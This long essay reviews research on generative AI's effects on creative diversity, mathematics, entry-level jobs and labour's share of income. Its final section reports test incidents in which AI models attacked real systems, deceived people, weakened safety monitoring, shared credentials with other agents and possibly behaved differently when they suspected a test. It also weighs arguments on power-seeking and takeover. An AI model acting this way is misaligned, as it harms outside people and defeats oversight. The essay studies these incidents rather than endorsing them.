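Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write eight-sentence stories with no help, with access to one opening idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. The published data contain 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories by 600 readers. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided ones, and the less creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who could get one idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than the unaided stories were.

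Writers have little reason to correct this by themselves. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that people who learn that AI makes their stories look more creative will want to use it more, which could reduce collective novelty further. Each writer gets the whole benefit of a better story but bears almost none of the harm from stories becoming more alike, an incentive problem that economists would recognise from overfishing.

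Other teams have found similar patterns. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. It also cites Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, who found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were more similar to one another than those from human brainstorming. The essay studies compared people with GPT-4, so they probably overstate the loss of diversity when people get help from AI but write the essays themselves.

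It is less clear how far these results apply to ordinary work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, so they couldn't predict how variety would change under a different design. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most of them left a person in charge of the writing, with AI making suggestions. Increasingly, AI does most of a job and a person steps in at one stage. This might reduce variety more than AI suggestions do, because people make fewer of the choices, or it might reduce it less if the person steps in when the main idea is decided.

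### When the AI is taken away

A tool that changes how people think does more damage than one that narrows their work only while they use it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), by Qinghan Liu and colleagues, followed 61 college students through several days of creative tasks and compared those who used ChatGPT with those who worked alone. The ChatGPT users did better while they had it. Without it, on the seventh day and again after a month, their performance fell back to its starting level, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the students who had worked alone.

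Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran two larger experiments, with 1,100 participants in all. Some participants first received direct answers from a model, others received coaching, and everyone then completed a final round without AI. The assistance helped while people had it, but the results suggested that it could make them less creative on their own afterwards. The two papers disagree somewhat about skill, because Liu's students lost only what they had gained. Neither study lasted long enough to show what years of use would do, and schoolchildren who have never written without AI have no earlier skill level to return to.

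### Similar answers from different models

If different companies' models tended to give different answers, competition between them would preserve some variety. Jiang and colleagues tested this by collecting 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made of a chatbot. Their main analysis covers 25 models. They first compared answers from the same model, and the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

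Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe an iPhone case, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train their models on similar data or on one another's output, but the companies keep the details secret. On these figures, a writer who switches chatbots gets much less of a second opinion than they might expect.

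Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity in those scores comes from answering the same question. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs from Jiang's own data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, scored above 0.8. The convergence is still real, because in one of Jiang's tests 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times that share.

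The original paper's best-known picture shows answers to "Write a metaphor about time" falling into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and some rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example exaggerates the problem.

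It is unknown whether people would do better. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd might well choose that comparison just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that AI had written most of them and did not use them. Researchers who want to measure what AI is displacing may have to do so soon, or watch people as they write.

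Changing the prompt can reduce the sameness somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out the answer most models would give and then do something else. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise reliably, and the researchers did not test the quality of the new answers. Companies could build such instructions into their products, which would help the many users who never think to ask. Jiang and colleagues also want changes in training, so that variety doesn't depend on what users request.

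### New mathematics

AI can do more than return the average of what it has read, and it can help with problems that nobody has solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* argues that the model combined existing ideas cleverly without inventing a new technique. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, thinks experts would have found the answer if they had looked for a counterexample. They hadn't looked because they had converged on the belief that the conjecture was true, a consensus the model did not follow.

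The results soon became harder to explain as recombination. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, they came from one model working on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof closely. In a talk announcement reproduced by Planet Musings (2026), she identifies the innovation as "a new code construction".

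These were problems that researchers cared about. When OpenAI released an earlier batch in the summer, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he cared deeply about the answers and had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the topics. In another case, reported by Quanta Magazine, AI found a mathematical object that was impossible according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

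These are strong counterexamples to the idea that AI can't originate anything, but they don't show that it will write original novels. Software can check whether a proof is right, so a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Developers can also train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers, however strange they look. Short stories have no equivalent check, so developers rely on readers' ratings, which favour whatever most readers already like. I therefore expect originality to come most easily where people can test an answer without relying on taste.

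A brilliant proof also adds little to a field's variety, and might even reduce it later. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so settling the old ones in bulk could leave the field short of good questions. This is plausible but untested, and there are signs of the opposite. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that the supposedly impossible object would lead to a "little bit of a zoo" as others generalised it. The more immediate problem is reading the proofs. In a post also carried by Planet Musings, the physicist Matt Strassler complains that most of OpenAI's October papers are long and extremely hard to read, and that there are too few experts to turn them into something other people can build on.

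### More papers, and thinner ones

Science as a whole has a similar problem with much weaker papers. Researchers post their work on arXiv, a free online repository, usually before a journal has reviewed it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

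According to The Insider, the repository's volunteer moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics, single projects split into several papers, and dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the repository's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submit many of the poor papers. Submissions to the AI section have grown more than sixfold in two years, while those elsewhere have doubled. Some of that growth must come from more people studying AI, not just from more people using it to write.

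These figures fit Gordon's forecast that the original share of what people produce will fall, but the amount of original work can grow even as its share falls. If 1,000 of 20,000 papers were original in one year and 1,500 of 40,000 two years later, the share would have dropped from 5% to under 4%, while the number of original papers would have risen by 50%. Readers would benefit only if they could find those papers. The cap on submissions reduces the number of papers without selecting the good ones, and it treats a careful researcher with three new results in a month the same way as someone who splits one result into three papers.

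## How AI shifts income away from creative and junior workers

Readers lose variety when stories become more alike, but writers and artists have a more immediate problem, because clients may settle for an average AI version if it costs almost nothing. Junior programmers and trainee accountants can lose work in the same way. Gordon's first risk, that fewer people will get the good jobs, therefore depends partly on how often employers make this choice.

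### From a cheaper task to a lower income

Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator £300 for a book cover. An AI system can now produce one for £5, and an editor spends £50 worth of time correcting it. The illustrator can now charge at most £55 plus whatever the difference in quality is worth to the publisher. If that is £40, the price of a human cover falls to £95. If the publisher switches to AI, the illustrator earns nothing, the editor earns £50, the AI company gets £5, and the publisher saves £245. Competition may force the publisher to pass this saving on to readers as cheaper books, but otherwise its owners keep it.

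French companies seem to expect to keep the savings from AI. Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the French central bank. The firms expected larger productivity gains and slightly fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, customers will get little of the savings, and most will go to the firms' owners, their remaining staff or their AI suppliers.

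Cheaper production can also create work for people. The French Treasury's economists, in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), describe two opposing effects: AI replaces some workers, but it also makes others more productive, which can increase the demand for labour. Which effect wins depends largely on how buyers respond to a lower price. If AI lets each worker produce twice as much and the price halves as a result, then

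human work after ÷ human work before = 2^(ε − 1)

where ε, the price elasticity of demand, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 41%, but each sale needs half the work, so the total amount of work falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales nearly triple and the work increases by 41%. A company needs only one set of annual accounts however little they cost, whereas it might order a great deal more software if programming became cheap.

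This calculation assumes that the price falls and that people still do part of the job. If firms keep their prices unchanged, as the French firms expect to, there is no reason to expect sales to rise. And if AI does the whole job, higher sales don't create more work for people.

Beginners are also vulnerable because AI raises the net cost of training them. A firm hires a trainee partly for the simple work she can do now and partly for the skilled worker she will become. If she costs £30,000 a year and does routine work worth £26,000, the firm is paying £4,000 to train her. Once AI can do the same routine work for £2,000, training her costs £28,000. The firm could avoid this cost by hiring experienced people trained elsewhere, but if every firm did so, there would eventually be too few of them.

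### Freelancers, image sellers and authors

Online platforms for freelancers gave some of the earliest measurements, because clients there buy work by the task and can stop at any time. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied one of them, Upwork, in a 2024 paper in *Organization Science*. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the occupations it affected most, such as writing and proofreading, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than they otherwise would have, and a record of good work didn't protect them.

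In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job advertisements and found larger effects. Advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for work that is harder to automate, and advertisements for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The two papers' results are compatible because a freelancer who loses one client may find another, so individual earnings can fall by less than the number of advertisements. Both papers cover the period soon after the tools came out, when the tools were much weaker than they are now. The losses may have grown since, although some freelancers may have moved to work that AI does badly.

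*Generative AI in Equilibrium*, by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam, examines an image marketplace that began to accept AI-made images. The new images crowded out some human-made images and some of their creators, but buyers had more to choose from. This fits the book cover example, in which the buyer gains and the illustrator loses.

Surveys reach people who don't sell through platforms, but they record what respondents believe. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain for a 2025 report. Of these, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, and 51% thought it was likely to replace their work entirely. Even the reported losses are uncertain, because a novelist offered a smaller advance can't easily tell whether AI was the reason. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said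 they had lost work to AI. These shares may be too high, because members who had lost work probably had more reason to reply.

Forecasts of creators' losses are even weaker evidence, because they don't measure income that anyone has actually lost. CISAC, an international confederation of royalty-collecting societies, forecast in December 2024 that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. That figure depends on assumptions about how much AI music people will listen to in place of human music, and CISAC has an interest in stronger copyright rules.

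### Young mathematicians

Mathematics is also a creative profession, and AI has recently done some of its most admired work. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT report a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, so they were not reacting to that release.

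Mathematicians don't sell theorems, so AI must affect their income differently from how it affects illustrators' income. A young mathematician competes for a university post by proving things that others could not. If a model can prove them from a single prompt, a hiring committee learns less about a candidate from a list of papers, and the candidate has less to offer. Universities would still need people to teach, but might not choose them for their research.

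The answers are expectations, and someone who thinks her chances have fallen may still stay. Permanent posts were already scarce before AI, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to find out how many leave. Even so, such a belief can do damage before anyone knows whether it is right, because the most able students can choose other careers.

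### Entry-level jobs in the United States

For employees, the most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could automate an occupation's tasks. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three rose by about 10%. That left 89 young workers in the exposed jobs for every 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, a shortfall of 19%.

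Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. So far, most of the income loss seems to fall on people who were never hired, while those who were hired earn about what they would have earned anyway.

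Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, based on users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had the model do tasks for them, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used it to help with their own work. This may be because AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and beginners have mainly the first kind.

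Other causes are possible. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune reported, which rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. But the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates has a much larger effect, halving the gap from about 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It could also mean that the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at what graduates have studied.

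The pandemic also makes the timing harder to interpret. The most exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and began to decline before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been before the pandemic. A return to normal would have ended there, but the decline has continued for more than three years.

The 19% figure may not apply to the whole country. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average employer, and a national census survey showed a gap of only 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mostly in education, health and public administration. So the result is most convincing for private-sector office jobs, the jobs Gordon had in mind.

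### France and Canada

In France, hiring of young workers has also fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, uses administrative hiring records. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap was about 21 percentage points for this age group and about 4 for people over 50. Hires of all kinds, including temporary ones, fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the others, so firms had not simply moved to temporary contracts.

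Young people also left exposed jobs less often. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that their departures from permanent contracts fell by 23%. It also reports that about 600 firms that use AI intensively hired fewer young people than other firms, but their total employment was not significantly lower. French law makes it hard to end a permanent contract, which gives firms a reason to adjust by not recruiting. The study can't establish that AI caused the change. It measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after the difference in hiring had appeared.

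A second French study casts some doubt on the idea that experience protects people. The credit insurer Coface and a research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, counted vacancies registered with the public employment service. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, vacancies had grown less in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones in the same sector. The shortfall was 14% for posts requiring under a year's experience and 16% for those requiring more than four years, and the differences between levels of experience were not statistically significant. Employers may be filling more senior posts from within, which would reduce vacancies without leaving experienced people out of work.

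Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of young people. Its study, described in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could replace people. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, suggests that firms hired too many programmers in the pandemic and then corrected for it. He also points to American tariffs and rapid population growth, which affected the whole labour market.

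Canadian evidence is mixed. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those from less exposed ones, but workers in both kinds of occupation still lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. The comparison goes back to 2019, so AI can't explain all of the change.

### Why the studies give different answers

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose that young people hold 1,000 jobs in an exposed occupation, and that firms hire 300 young workers and lose 300 each year. If hires then fell by 28% and departures by 23%, as in France, firms would hire 216 and lose 231, leaving 15 fewer young workers after a year, a drop of 1.5%. A large fall in hiring can therefore accompany a small fall in employment. The American figure of 19%, by contrast, accumulated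 over three and a half years.

A hiring rate can stay the same while both hiring and employment fall, because it divides hires by the number of people employed. If young people's jobs in an occupation fell from 1,000 to 890 and monthly hires from 32 to 28.5, the rate would be 3.2% both times. This may explain some of the difference between Canada and the United States, but probably not all of it, since Statistics Canada also found that youth employment had grown weakly both in jobs exposed to AI and in those that weren't.

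The studies also define young workers and exposed jobs differently. The Canadian study counts young workers from age 15, so it includes teenagers in shops and restaurants, whose jobs are little guide to graduate careers. It also separates jobs that AI could take over from those it would mostly help with, whereas the main American comparison uses exposure alone. The French team had an AI model score 16,740 skills, then lowered the scores for work that needs experience or human contact, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. A lawyer might be classed as highly exposed under one of these methods and as assisted by AI under another.

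Statistics Canada tested whether hiring had left its historical range or departed from an existing trend. This test could miss a slow effect for years if the effect began during a downturn. The American and French researchers compared jobs exposed to AI with other jobs over the same period. That makes a slow effect easier to see, but the comparison also picks up anything else that has hurt office work since 2022, such as the move to working from home.

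Together, the studies support a narrower claim than Gordon's. Firms in the United States and France have cut hiring of young people more in office jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs. AI is a plausible cause of part of this, though how large a part is unknown. Alliancy notes that in Denmark, researchers found that AI changed people's tasks but had no detectable effect on average earnings or hours.

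### Who gets the jobs that remain

Gordon also expects people with connections to take more of the openings that are left. The studies above can't test this, because payroll records, vacancy counts and labour force surveys don't record whom applicants knew. The only support for it is indirect. *When Strong Ties Are Strong* (Kramarz and Nordström Skans, 2014) examined where young Swedes found their first proper job. Many went to work where a parent already worked, and this was more common when unemployment was high. If AI makes openings scarcer, connections might well matter more.

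But the same study found that parents mattered most for young people with little education or poor grades. Gordon is worried about the skilled professions, where the Swedish effect was weaker. Researchers could test her claim directly by checking whether the share of recruits who join a parent's employer has risen faster since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. AI might also make connections more valuable for a reason she doesn't mention, which is that employers have more reason to trust a recommendation from someone they know when anyone can produce a good application in a minute.

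AI's effect on inequality also depends on which jobs are exposed, and many exposed jobs are badly paid. In French business administration, clerical employees earn an average of 13.10 euros an hour after deductions and score 96 out of 100 for exposure, while managers earn 29.70 euros and score 73, Clubic reports. About 63% of the most exposed workers are women. In industry the order is reversed, with engineers and technical managers scoring 66 and manual workers 28. AI could therefore widen the pay gap between clerks and managers in administration while narrowing the gap between manual workers and engineers in industry.

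### Labour's share of national income

Any large shift of income from workers to the owners of companies and machines should eventually appear in the national accounts. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported by International Business Times. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

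Labour's share of income can fall even while pay rises. If workers receive 50 dollars of every 100, and their pay then grows by 4% while total income grows by 6%, they receive 52 dollars out of 106, or 49.1%. A falling share also isn't enough to show that AI is the cause. The American labour share was already declining in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT, and economists have attributed this to offshoring, weaker unions, the market power of large firms and earlier kinds of automation, all of which may still be contributing.

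AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing anybody. When a chipmaker sells chips to a data centre at a high profit margin, its profit adds to capital income, even if no company has yet used those chips to do a person's job. The labour share measured here includes employees' pay but not self-employed earnings, so it doesn't directly fall when an illustrator loses freelance commissions.

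The payroll data allow a rough estimate of how much income the missing entry-level jobs could account for. Workers aged 22 to 25 are under 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. If AI caused the entire difference between an 11% fall and a 10% rise in employment, at most about 1.2% of all jobs would be missing. At average wages, those jobs would pay about 0.6% of national income, but the actual share would be lower because young people earn less than average.

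## How speculative the loss of control still is

Researchers disagree about how much AI has changed jobs, culture and persuasion, but they can measure those changes. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, and the case for addressing that danger later relies on its being speculative. For people to lose control permanently, AI systems would need to be capable of large-scale damage, have goals or habits that conflict with what people want, and have an opportunity to act, such as an internet connection. People would also have to fail to correct or stop them. The events of 2026 provide evidence about each of these four conditions, mostly from tests that went wrong.

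### Tests that reached real targets

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during exercises that required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and stopped once it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

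Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It changed its view after re-running the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly less likely to attack, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it carry on. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious, though few of those runs can have given a model the same opportunity.

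The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and invented a reviewer to vouch for it. When another user objected, the model denied any wrongdoing and substituted a new malicious version, presented as a correction. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

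AISI's researchers then recreated the incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed the same inconsistency.

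In a larger experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the others.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
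| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A score of zero doesn't always indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The newest Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The experiments also covered only cybersecurity exercises, with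 the companies' usual filters against cyberattacks switched off.

One of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security firm Sophos, McKerchar calls this "more of a containment story than an attacker story", meaning that ordinary security measures could have prevented it. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. ABC News then reported two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. These two cases bear more directly on loss of control than the break-ins do, because companies rely on monitoring to learn that something is wrong. But OpenAI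 did find out, and it's unclear whether the agents were avoiding oversight or were just careless with it.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between agents in its own four incidents. In one run from AISI's incident, however, iTnews reports that a Mythos 5 agent posted its account credentials publicly so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later left instructions for working together. The agents were still trying to complete the exercise.

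### Whether AI would seek power

A model that breaks rules to finish an exercise is a long way from one that tries to take over. Many people who expect a takeover rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power, money and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea combines three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will therefore pursue power. Predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger one, that the agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

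Showing that AI systems will have slightly wrong goals is therefore not enough. Thorstad points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would also be misaligned. The well-known examples of AI learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. Language models understand much more about what people want. When Thorstad told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

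AISI's results undermine this last piece of evidence. Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when asked, then attacked anyway, so a model's answer about a hypothetical case is a poor guide to its behavior during a long, difficult task. The rest of Thorstad's argument has held up better. In the incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 did look for money, trying to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. This fits the claim that AI will pursue resources when a task requires them, but nothing in the published incidents suggests that Mythos 5 sought power over people.

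Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. A small example shows the basic idea behind the best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Suppose an agent gets one outcome if it is switched off, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite will be one of the three in 75% of cases, so most goals favour staying on. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim either. The example doesn't show what the agent would do to people who tried to switch it off. Developers also don't choose goals at random, although the 2026 incidents show that they don't always get the behaviour they intended.

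### How quickly AI is improving

Present models may be too limited to take over, but future ones will arrive sooner if AI helps to build them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its former pace without AI.

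The estimate could be too high because it rests on tasks that are easy to check, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details might give competitors a roadmap for going faster. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

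People still run the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI will be designing its own successors in less than a year, but adds that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit bottlenecks. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

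Faster progress leaves people less time to correct models. If researchers need a year to understand and fix a fault like the one in Mythos 5, models will advance as much in that year as they used to in two. None of this indicates that models are becoming less obedient.

### The argument from human failings

Gordon called her article *The biggest risks of AI don't come from it getting smarter*. On this view, the danger comes from people who choose bad objectives, trust machines too much or misuse them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. On this argument, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over, because there are already good reasons to reduce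 those failings, whatever one thinks about extinction.

The 2026 incidents fit the first step well. People left test environments connected to the internet and switched off the filters. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers working separately could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous together. A defender of the argument could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing, but then every technological disaster comes down to human failings, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. To find out which failings matter, researchers may have to study the scenarios they would neglect if they followed the argument. Anthropic, for example, tested its models before release, but had never tried an exercise that had no permitted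 solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. General carefulness wouldn't have been enough to prevent that oversight, because someone had to think of the situation first.

The incidents also count against Gordon's title. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both held back mainly because of practical obstacles, and the more capable Mythos 5 attempted delivery far more often. Attempts by OpenAI's models also increased from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. A system with a harmful tendency can do more damage as it gets smarter, even if people are to blame for the tendency. But capability alone doesn't determine how a model behaves, since Anthropic's later models were much more restrained.

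Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, give a different reason for calm. They distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it, and expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, after the technology has proved reliable in less important ones. This is plausible for hospitals and power stations, but less reassuring about AI companies, which adopt their own models early and give them extensive access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside such companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Keeping one going after people began to look for it would be much harder than starting it.

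### Chances to intervene

Sceptics can accept that dangerous AI is possible and still argue that people will have many chances to prevent a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until the whole economy was automated, and that people could reconsider at each stage before then. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, but he has since become more worried.

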